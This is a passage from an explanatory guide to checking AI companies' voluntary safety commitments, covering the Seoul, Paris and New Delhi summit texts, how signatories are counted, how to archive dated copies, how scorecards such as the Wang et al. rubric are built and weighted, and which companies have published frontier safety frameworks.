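Nine of the first 16 companies to sign were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. These names come from a copy of the UK government's text that AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, collected on 22 September 2024. According to the change log on the official page, the UK government added four more companies on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

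The easiest promise to check is in the opening paragraph, which readers who go straight to numbered paragraph I will miss. The companies "undertake" to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. This promise does well on all six questions because it has named companies, a firm verb, a definite act, a date, a document that anyone can read and no stated exception to publishing it. The date is a problem only for the four companies that were added late. An early 2025 version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, included one of them, the Chinese company 01.AI, among the signatories without a framework. It would be harsh to judge 01.AI by the same standard as companies that had almost nine months.

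The opening also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publicly announce the change and give their reasons. A company can therefore weaken its framework without breaking its commitments. The companies also affirm a list of "current best practices" that have no deadlines, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do something dangerous) and public reporting of what their models can and cannot do.

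A footnote defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This may be the largest exception in the document, because a signatory whose best model is a year behind its rivals' could argue that the commitments do not apply to any of its models.

In **paragraph I**, the companies promise to assess the risks of their models throughout the models' life. They must do this before deploying a model, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. They "should" also consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations, including those by independent outsiders. A company that released a frontier model without assessing its risks would clearly break this promise, but one that used only its own staff to assess them might not.

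Under paragraph II, each company has to set its own thresholds for severe risks and monitor how close its models are to them. It "should" also explain how it chose them, give specific examples of intolerable situations and take input from trusted actors. These include, "as appropriate", its home government, meaning that of the country where it has its headquarters. The paragraph therefore gives a British minister no special standing to question Amazon or Anthropic, even though Britain co-hosted the summit.

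Under another footnote, which is more helpful to outsiders, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. To take two invented examples, "unacceptable harm to society" would fail this test because nobody could tell when a model had reached it, while "helps a novice to complete a laboratory task that novices otherwise fail" would pass because someone could run the experiment.

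In **paragraph III**, the companies promise to "articulate" how they will identify and implement safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). Strictly, this commits them only to describing safeguards. But they also promised to develop their models responsibly, and a company that described safeguards without using them could hardly claim to be doing that.

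Paragraph IV contains a weaker and a stronger promise. In the weaker one, the companies will set out the processes they "intend to follow" if a model reaches a threshold, including continuing only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the stronger one, they "commit not to develop or deploy" a model at all, "in the extreme", if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The UK government's summary says they would stop if they could not "sufficiently" mitigate the risks. This is fair, but it does not make clear that the company itself sets the threshold, measures the risk and judges whether its safeguards work.

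A company could therefore avoid stopping work on a model by raising the threshold. It would owe the public an explanation under the opening paragraph. Outsiders could also compare the old and new versions of its framework, which is likely to be more productive than looking for a model that a company secretly decided not to build.

**Paragraphs V and VI** mostly commit the companies to making an effort. The companies promise to "continually invest" in their ability to carry out the earlier paragraphs, but they name no sum. They also promise to follow those paragraphs, review their internal governance, and assign roles and "sufficient resources". An outsider can ask which person or committee is responsible, but can rarely judge whether the resources are sufficient.

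Under **paragraph VII**, the companies have to be publicly transparent about how they implement the preceding commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The commercial exception applies only where disclosure would reveal secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit", so a company has to weigh secrecy against the public interest. The companies "should" still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments. If a company refuses to publish something, it is reasonable to ask which exception it relies on and whether it gave the information to a government. The company can answer both questions without revealing what it withheld.

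**Paragraph VIII** commits the companies to explaining how, if at all, outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the models' risks, judging whether the safety framework is adequate and checking whether the company adheres to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involves no outsiders can keep the promise by saying so, but it breaks the promise if it never mentions the subject. A company that only names the outside testers of its latest model has explained the risk assessment, but still has to explain who, if anybody, judges the framework and checks the company's adherence to it.

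### The New Delhi company commitments

IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, a page on the Indian government's summit website, has the official texts of both the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments and the governments' declaration. It is the right place to start because the live announcement was confusing. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced two commitments but then listed four, and the last two repeated parts of the second. The transcript also gives the names of the Indian developers BharatGen and Gnani.ai as "Bharat Jain" and "Jani". IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) has the correct names.

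CPPR, an Indian think tank, gives the number of companies as 13 in *India AI Summit*, as do Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India. Vaishnaw called 12 company leaders onto the stage. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names 11 companies. Seven of these had also signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four are Indian: BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI and Soket. A company missing from a press list may still have signed, so anyone planning to criticise it by name should first find it in the official document.

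ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), a report from the news agency PTI, sets out the promises in detail. The companies "will publish" their findings on how people use AI by the next AI summit, which is a firm commitment with a deadline, though nobody knew the date when the companies agreed to it. The next summit is now due on 21 June 2027, which gives them 16 months, compared with the 12 months between Paris and New Delhi. The phrase "the next AI Summit" could also be misread, because Ireland and Saudi Arabia had announced "Global AI Summits" for later in 2026 (Casovan, 2026, *Notes from the AI Governance Center*). These are not part of the series, and a critic who mistook one of them for the deadline would accuse the companies too early.

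This promise is modest. The companies do not have to publish any particular figures, so a single chart might be enough. They can publish "either directly" or, where relevant, through contributions to international efforts, in which case there may be no document with the company's name on it. Any publication also has to be consistent with their commitments on user privacy. Some companies were already doing this before New Delhi. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, for instance, gives estimates of AI adoption by country. To find out whether the promise changed anything, a checker needs to compare what each company published before February 2026 with what comes out by June 2027.

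The second commitment, on languages and cultures, is much looser. According to ThePrint, the companies "aspire" to improve performance for users around the world and will "work to advance" evaluation. Most firmly, they "will evaluate" their systems on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts". But each company chooses the languages, the tests and the AI systems. A company could test one model in two widely spoken languages and plausibly claim to have kept this part of the promise. It would still have to work with local groups on evaluations for under-represented languages, but the commitment sets no minimum for that work.

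These evaluations have no deadline, and the companies do not promise to publish the results. The Asia Group expects the companies to report progress on both commitments through established channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, a common format in which organisations disclose how they manage AI risks. Using this framework is voluntary, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was revising the format in March 2026.

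The main promises from the two summits compare as follows:

| Question | Seoul: publish a safety framework | Seoul: hold back a dangerous model | New Delhi: publish usage insights | New Delhi: evaluate languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | 16 companies, later 20 | The same companies | 13 companies | The same companies |
| Verb | "Undertake" | "Commit not to" | "Will publish" | "Will evaluate", but also "aspire" and "work to" |
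| Act | Publish a document on severe risks | Neither develop nor deploy the model | Publish statistics on use | Test on some languages and contexts |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | None, since it applies whenever the case arises | Geneva summit, June 2027 | None |
| Evidence | The document | Often none in public | The statistics | No promise to publish results |
| Way out | None stated, though approaches may change with public reasons | The company sets the threshold and judges the risk | Privacy, or a contribution to an international effort | The company chooses languages, tests and systems |

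The New Delhi promise to publish usage insights is nearly as easy to check as the Seoul promise to publish a framework. But the Seoul text is stronger overall, because it may require a company to give up a product. A company could keep both New Delhi commitments in full without changing how it builds or releases any model, partly because they are meant instead to inform policy on jobs and skills and to make AI work for more people.

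### What governments declared at Paris and New Delhi

The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with its list of signatories, contains very few promises. Many of its verbs describe past actions. For example, the participants report that founding members "have launched" a platform and that they themselves "have discussed" energy. Outsiders can check these reports, but they are not promises. The participants also say they "will keep addressing" the risks AI poses to the integrity of information, but they give no date and don't say what would count as success.

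On the Seoul commitments, the governments merely "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Leaders also only "note" the companies' commitments in the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian government republished, so the wording probably isn't a retreat by the French hosts. Governments have been careful from the start not to adopt the companies' promises as their own.

The firmest promise in the Paris statement is that participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to initiate a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. Both now exist, but the participants had already agreed to them at the UN, so their creation is weak evidence that the Paris summit achieved anything. The statement also welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. The agency's head gave the launch date, 10 April 2025, in a speech reported by Climate Action. Delivering the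 observatory was therefore the agency's responsibility, since the governments had only welcomed it.

Comparing drafts can show when a host removed something. In the 7 February 2025 version of the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the participants stated that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the published version, they only take note of discussions in other forums. The earlier sentence would have allowed someone to ask for the mapping. The Council recorded that its member states had endorsed the statement on the evening of 6 February, so this sentence seems to have changed after their vote.

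The New Delhi Declaration is even looser. The revised draft of 10 February 2026 from the Council of the European Union sets no deadlines and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In it, the participants "take note" six times and "remain committed" to "advancing our shared aspirations". Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’* reported that the final text contained no concrete commitments.

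Summaries can make a summit promise sound stronger than it is. The Asia Group describes the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, one of the summit's outputs, as "committing nations" to expand affordable access to AI. In the draft declaration, governments only take note of the charter as a "voluntary and non-binding framework". Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter, so readers should not attribute even its mild terms to everyone who signed the declaration.

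Translation can also change the meaning. Swissinfo's headline has the countries calling for "safe" AI, but the article was adapted from French, and the English draft uses "secure, trustworthy and robust". Singh and colleagues found that the final declaration never uses the word "safety" and saw this as part of a move away from Bletchley's concerns. Someone who relied on the translated quotation could miss this change or even argue the opposite.

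### Counting the signatories

On 21 February 2026, Vaishnaw announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) lists both, but the 81 in its headline differs from the official total of 88 quoted in the article.

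The three late additions brought the total to 89 countries and two organisations by 24 February. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, correctly refers to 91 "countries and international organizations", but Casovan's article gives 91 countries. Global Government Forum's figure of 89 countries and the EU matches the official total if IFAD is left out. Singh and colleagues give 92 twice, once for countries and organisations together and once for countries alone, with the EU and IFAD in addition. At least one of these must be wrong, unless they refer to different dates.

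The Paris figures vary in the same way. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, including the Vatican, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, which makes 60 signatories. Climate Action counted 63, including 61 countries, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Singh and colleagues count 57 states.

It is safest to count the names on an official list and write, for example, "By 24 February 2026, 89 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration", which is clumsy but hard to misunderstand. This also allows a proper comparison with Paris. New Delhi had broader support by either measure, with 89 countries against 58 and 91 signatories against 60. For a question to one particular government, the checker only needs to find that government's name on the list.

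### Saving dated copies

Official pages change, and their owners do not always record how. The British government keeps a better change log than most, but for 7 February 2025 it recorded only that it had added "additional organisations". To find out which ones, a reader has to compare the current list with an older copy such as AGORA's. The New Delhi documents may be easier to lose, because the links that Singh and colleagues give for them lead to a commercial cloud-hosting address and could stop working if somebody reorganises the website.

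The simplest protection is to submit the page to a public web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores a copy with the date and time. Because the archive is independent, nobody can easily accuse the checker of altering the copy. Archives often fail to save linked files, so it is best to submit each PDF separately and download it too. The checker should also record the title, publisher, web address and any "last updated" date, and check that the copy includes the footnotes, which AGORA warns its own copies may omit. The Seoul text, for example, defines frontier AI in a footnote.

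A cryptographic hash can help prove later that a file has not changed. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file's contents, and in practice even a small change to the file produces a completely different string. One record of the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gives the capture time as 20:27:48 UTC on 19 April 2026 and includes a hash made with the common SHA-256 method. A hash cannot prove that the file came from the French presidency, which is why the independent archive matters. Hashes work better for PDFs than for web pages, because a new menu or advertisement changes a page's hash even if the statement is the same.

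Saving copies of a summit text on the day of publication, a week later and shortly before the next summit would catch most changes. The first copy matters most because nobody can make it later.

### The defence of loose wording

Governments and companies are more willing to sign a text that commits them to little. The Asia Group argues that the New Delhi Declaration's non-binding frameworks made it easier for a diverse group of countries to endorse. Those countries included the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The United States endorsed the declaration even though a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, had "totally" rejected global governance of AI the day before it came out. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, took this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal governance.

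This is a reasonable defence of the declaration, but the evidence for it is mixed. The Paris statement was also non-binding, yet the United States refused to sign it, apparently because of its subject matter. Loose wording may have been necessary to get the American signature, but it was not enough. The argument is weaker for companies. At Seoul, 16 companies from six countries accepted a text with a deadline and a promise to hold back dangerous models. All seven global companies that The Asia Group names as New Delhi signatories had already accepted those stricter terms.

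Loose wording also suits a technology that changes quickly. If the Seoul text had named particular tests in May 2024, companies might now be running tests that their models pass easily and that reveal little about the risks. The text gives the "evolving state of the science" as the reason for letting companies change their approaches. Loose promises can also be a first step towards stricter ones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of AI, told the news agency AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely insignificant". He hoped countries would build on them to develop legally binding ones.

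The main objection is that nobody can break a promise if it is vague enough, so those who make it improve their reputation at no risk. Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* criticises the New Delhi texts for mentioning the perils of AI in general terms but often lacking concrete and binding mechanisms to deal with them. After Seoul, a journalist asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given reports that three of four major developers had not yet provided the testing access they had agreed to at Bletchley. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called the company commitments "a historic first", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

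Changing technology is a good reason to leave methods open, but not to leave out the date or the evidence. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework let each company choose its own tests and thresholds, yet it had a deadline and a result that anyone could look for. Under the New Delhi commitment on languages, companies could likewise have chosen their own tools and still promised to publish, by the Geneva summit, which models they had tested, in which languages and with what results.

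## Turning a promise into checks that can be scored

Reading a promise closely shows what a company committed to do. To find out whether the company did it, a checker has to turn the promise into indicators, which are narrow questions that evidence can answer. The indicators and the rules for scoring them together form a rubric.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest rubric so far for scoring AI companies' pledges. Sixteen companies made these pledges to the White House rather than at a summit, seven in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024. But nine of the 16 were also among the first to sign the Seoul commitments, and the same method works for both.

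### From eight commitments to 480 scores

The White House text contains eight commitments, ranging from testing models for dangerous abilities to helping with society's greatest challenges. It doesn't specify how much a company must do to fulfill any of them. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the commitments into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, and took the wording of each indicator from the text. For example, they made four indicators from the seventh commitment, in which the companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with misuse of a product), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children.

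Borrowing the wording helps keep scorers from marking companies down for things they never agreed to do. But nobody can look up whether a company "protects children", so the researchers also wrote criteria for each indicator. The criteria for this one, none of which appear in the White House text, required a company to work with organisations that fight child sexual abuse material, and to design services or release tools that make such misuse harder. Paying for outside research was not enough.

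Scoring criteria can add demands that a promise does not state. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information with governments because it had published material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The scorers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure, which the promise does not explicitly require. Their reading is sensible, since the promise would otherwise add little to the separate promise of public reporting, but Meta's reading is also possible. Much of the judgement in a rubric goes into its criteria, so they are the first thing to read in a scorecard.

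Wang and colleagues developed the criteria while scoring, as disagreements came up. This is practical, because some ambiguities appear only when two people apply the same criterion, but it also lets the answers influence the criteria. It is safer to test the criteria on two or three companies, finalize them, and then score every company from the beginning.

The researchers judged each company only on what it had published itself by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, product policies, safety frameworks and model cards, in which developers report what a model can do and how they tested it. They did not use news reports, leaks or outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company could then control its own score by deciding what to publish. After collecting the main documents by hand, the researchers used a script to put a standard question about each company and indicator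 to Perplexity, an AI search service. They then read the pages it linked to. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

Each of the 16 companies received a 1 or 0 on each of 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored all 480 independently and gave a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and all four researchers then discussed the other 117 until they agreed.

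The paper calls this "substantial agreement", which is generous. Two people who each answer yes about half the time would agree on about half the questions by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure which corrects for luck, would be roughly 0.5 here, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, assuming both scorers answered yes about as often as in the final scores. On average, the two disagreed on seven of a company's 30 indicators, each worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, 83% to 80%, is only one indicator, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

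Wang and colleagues do not report showing companies their draft scores. In 2024, by contrast, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had addressed each commitment. Six replied, and its findings largely agreed with those of the later study. Letting companies respond to their draft scores would still have helped to catch documents that the search had missed, because companies often bury them deep in their websites or take them down. A company that sees its draft score might hurriedly publish something to gain a mark, but a scorer can prevent this by accepting only documents that were already public on the cut-off date.

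The researchers published a reason for each score, so readers can challenge the scores. Amazon, for instance, did not get the mark for testing all the listed risks because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication (a model making copies of itself) or for the effects of tool use. Anthropic got the mark, but the published reason mentions neither risk. Another entry records that Anthropic tested for autonomous replication, so its score may be right, but Amazon could still fairly ask whether the researchers held both companies to the same standard.

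### What the companies scored

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four (13%). These figures are from the paper's September 2025 version and cover only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
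|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) | 10 (11 in the abstract) |

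The paper gives two results for the security of model weights, the commitment on which companies did worst by either count. In the abstract, the average is 17% and 11 of the 16 companies score zero, whereas in the detailed scores the average is 23% and ten companies score zero. The whole difference is due to Palantir, a data analytics company. It gets full marks in the detailed scores because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models and so had nothing to protect, but the abstract's figures count it as a zero.

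Commercial interest explains part of the pattern. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Companies have much less reason to describe how they guard their models, and some reason to keep this private.

Two indicators do little to distinguish the companies. All 16 got the mark for joining a forum on safety standards, because all belonged to a large consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. None got the mark for helping citizens to understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education and literacy, but the scorers denied OpenAI the mark because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. When every company fails an indicator, the criterion may be too strict.

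The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership itself counted as evidence for two of the 30 indicators, one on sharing information with other companies and one on sharing information about risks, so it could account for up to 7 points of the 34-point gap.

Early signatories also did better. The first seven companies averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, their high scores are weak evidence that the commitments changed anything. Apple had only about five months, which may excuse some of the points it missed.

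### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no company document good enough to earn the mark, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to tell the public what they had done. A company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on them if it published nothing about them.

Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming, because there was no evidence that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. An outsider cannot tell whether Salesforce fell short of the commitment or covered these areas without saying so publicly.

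Companies may deliberately stay silent about how they protect model weights, since the details could help a thief. But they could presumably say safely whether they have a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic got the mark for this because its safety framework indicated that it had one.

Scorers still have good reason to count silence against companies. If silence carried no penalty, the company that published least would be the hardest to fault, and the more open ones would be judged on every gap in their documents. The companies also made these promises in public and got credit for them. But scorers then have to describe the result accurately. They can say that companies in the study showed evidence for about half of what they promised, but not that the companies kept about half of their promises.

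The scores can also be too high. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them. Meta got the mark for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues point out that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The ban on outside sources can also inflate scores, because a damaging news report could not count against a company.

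Wang and colleagues would rather fix the problem in the commitments themselves. They suggest, for example, that six months after making a commitment, companies should publish a report on what they did about each part of it. Independent auditors could help where the evidence has to stay secret. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed new White House commitments in September 2026, focused on independent audits and internal controls. If the auditors publish even a yes or no on each point, outsiders will be able to base their scores on those answers instead of on a company's failure to report.

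### Choices that change the score

Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no scores rather than graded ones because they are simpler and leave less room for subjective judgement. But a company that nearly meets a criterion gets no credit. Amazon described the methods of its adversarial testing but not the results, and got the same zero as Adobe, for which the search found no relevant evidence.

Half marks would separate the two companies. But a three-level scale gives scorers two boundaries to argue about instead of one, and the total depends on how much partial delivery is worth, as it did in The Future Society's score for the Paris summit. A yes-or-no check is enough for a definite act, such as publishing a document by a certain date. Grades work better for judging quality, as long as the rubric describes what earns each grade.

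Every indicator in the study counts the same, so a commitment counts for more if the researchers drew more indicators from it. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the total, while rewards for reporting flaws have two and make up 7%. This difference arises because the text on reporting lists more things to do, not because the researchers judged reporting to be more than three times as important.

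If all eight commitments count equally instead, the average falls from 53% to 49%. Microsoft also overtakes Google, because it did better on securing model weights and on rewards for reporting flaws, which now count for more. A scorer could also weight commitments by importance, since protecting a dangerous model from theft probably matters more than joining a forum. Others may disagree, so it is best to publish the results under more than one weighting.

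A company's score can depend on how a promise is split into indicators. The companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in their AI systems, or to include these systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The rubric makes each alternative a separate indicator, so Adobe, which had extended its existing programme to AI, scored 50% for a promise it had apparently kept in full. Four other companies lost half their marks for the same reason. If either alternative is enough, the average for this commitment rises from 34% to 50%.

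Eight of the 16 companies had no models that produced images or sound, so the promise to watermark such content did not apply to them. The study gave them full marks for it anyway. These 32 marks are an eighth of all the marks that companies received. Four of Inflection's 11 marks came from this promise, and without the watermarking indicators it would have scored 27% instead of 37%.

Giving these companies zeros would be worse, because it would punish them for not selling a product. Leaving the indicators out of the company's total is usually fairest, but companies then have different totals, so the scorecard should show how many indicators each score is based on. For Palantir and model weights, the average is 23% if the company passes by default, 17% if it fails, and 18% if the scorer leaves it out.

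A more carefully written promise would avoid much of this problem. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to particular companies or their place in the supply chain. They cite the 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because the two companies run different platforms.

### A worked example: the New Delhi promise on usage data

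The New Delhi promise on usage data can be scored the same way. According to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026), the companies will publish, alone or through an international effort, "statistical insights derived from anonymised, aggregated and taxonomised [sorted into categories] usage data".

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, signed this commitment. In March 2027 it publishes a twelve-page report on how people use its chatbot, with charts that divide the use into 20 kinds of work, from programming to translation. The report does not specify whether the figures come from usage records or a customer survey, and it never mentions anonymisation. Larkfield describes the report as a one-off.

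Six indicators cover the promise. The last column gives the weights a scorer might choose if they thought publishing real data on time mattered most.

| Indicator | What earns a yes | Larkfield | Equal weight | Unequal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publication | New statistics on use since 19 February 2026, in the company's own report or in an international one that names it as a contributor | Yes | 1 | 3 |
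| 2. Deadline | Anyone can read them by 21 June 2027 | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Usage data | The company states that the figures come from records of use | Unclear | 1 | 2 |
| 4. Anonymised | The company states that it removed identifying details | Unclear | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Aggregated and taxonomised | The figures describe groups of uses, in categories that the company names | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Comparison over time | The company commits to later figures in the same categories | No | 1 | 1 |

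The sixth indicator is open to challenge because the companies only "recognise" that good measures of AI use help to "enable meaningful comparison over time", but do not promise to provide one. A strict scorer would leave this indicator out, and anyone who includes it should say that it tests an aim rather than a promise.

Larkfield's score is the points for its yes answers divided by the points available. Counting silence as failure keeps every indicator's points in the total available, while leaving out unclear indicators reduces that total.

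| | Silence counts as failure | Unclear indicators left out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3 of 6 = 50% | 3 of 4 = 75% |
| Unequal weights | 6 of 10 = 60% | 6 of 7 = 86% |

The same twelve pages can therefore score from 50% to 86%, depending on the method. A scorer who chose the method after seeing the results could make Larkfield look mediocre or excellent. Other weights would widen the range further. If a privacy group gave anonymisation 4 points out of 10, usage data 2 and the rest 1 each, and counted silence as failure, Larkfield would score 30%.

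The next step is to ask Larkfield about the two unclear points. If it can show that the figures come from anonymised records of use, its score with equal weights rises to 5 of 6, or 83%; otherwise it stays at 50%. Until Larkfield answers, the scorer can report a range of 50% to 83%, or state that the company met three indicators, missed one and left two unclear. The second option is less likely to make a headline, but readers learn more from it than from any of the percentages.

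The indicators also depend on one another. A company that publishes nothing fails all six, which is reasonable when this promise is scored alone. But in a larger rubric, that one omission would count as six failures, so a scorer might give the other five indicators less weight.

Anthropic's web page matching its activities to its voluntary commitments shows what the evidence might look like. Wang and colleagues recommended an earlier version as a model for other companies. In July 2026 Anthropic stated there that it had published six editions of its Economic Index, each based on millions of anonymised conversations with its model Claude, and that it was releasing the underlying dataset. It listed the New Delhi commitments among those this work relates to.

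This looks like a strong case for most of the six indicators, but a scorer would still have to open the reports and check their dates and categories. Anthropic launched the index in February 2025, a year before the New Delhi summit, so the scorer should decide in advance whether a new edition of an existing series counts. It probably should, because the companies promised to publish, not to start something new. But a perfect score would then not be evidence that the commitment had changed what Anthropic did.

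Scorers can also look at the Hiroshima reporting framework, whose first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Brookings found that the format made the reports hard to compare and recommended stronger verification. Scorers can use the reports to find documents and data, but should be wary of giving marks for unchecked answers.

### Signs of a poor scorecard

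A reader with only a few minutes can look for these faults:

- The scorecard gives a percentage for each company but not the individual scores, reasons and sources behind it.
- It has no cut-off date, or it compares companies that had very different amounts of time to act.
- Some indicators ask for things that are not in the promise.
- The headline says that companies "broke" promises when the scorers only failed to find evidence.
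- Companies get marks by default for promises that do not apply to them, and the totals do not show how many.
- The ranking separates companies that are only one or two indicators apart.
- One person did all the scoring, or several did and the scorecard does not say how often they disagreed.
- The scorers do not explain their weights or show how the results would change under others.
- The companies had no chance to correct mistakes, or they could change their scores with documents published after the cut-off.

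## Checking the safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Anyone with a search engine can check in a few minutes whether each company published one. Several research groups have studied whether the frameworks contain what the companies promised and whether they are any good, and the groups' answers differ.

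### Which companies published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), an American non-profit that monitors technology companies, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker nine days after the deadline. The tracker gives each of the 16 original signatories a letter grade for the quality of its commitments as written and, where there is evidence, as carried out. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. In the group's view, ten of the 16, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise.

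Those ten companies had failed in different ways. METR's list from early 2025 shows no framework for severe risks from six of the original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These are probably the six that got an F. The other four had published something that The Midas Project considered incomplete. xAI's document was only a draft, but Meta had published its framework a week before the summit, so not all ten had missed the deadline.

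The count also depends on what qualifies as a framework. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR mentioned both documents but left them out of its list of published policies. Samsung might argue that a model small enough for a phone is not frontier AI, in which case it had little to do to keep its promise.

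The four companies that joined in February 2025 were Magic, MiniMax, NVIDIA and 01.AI. Magic already had a framework and NVIDIA published one later, bringing the total in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* to twelve. The most detailed study of the documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by the non-profit SaferAI. At the time of that study, still only twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework, and none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had done so.

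The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine large developers, has more recent information on seven of the signatories. It covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. By then, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework.

| Status | Signatories | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
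| Framework published | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA | Stelling and colleagues, late 2025 |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | METR, early 2025 |
| No framework | Mistral AI, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | Stelling and colleagues, late 2025 |

The evidence is about a year old, so anyone who wants to criticise a company in the last row should check its website first.

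Chinese companies without a framework still have to follow Chinese rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that developers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed in Seoul. But Zhang and colleagues found that China's regulations mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. These regulations therefore don't replace the documents that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised, which would set danger levels in advance.

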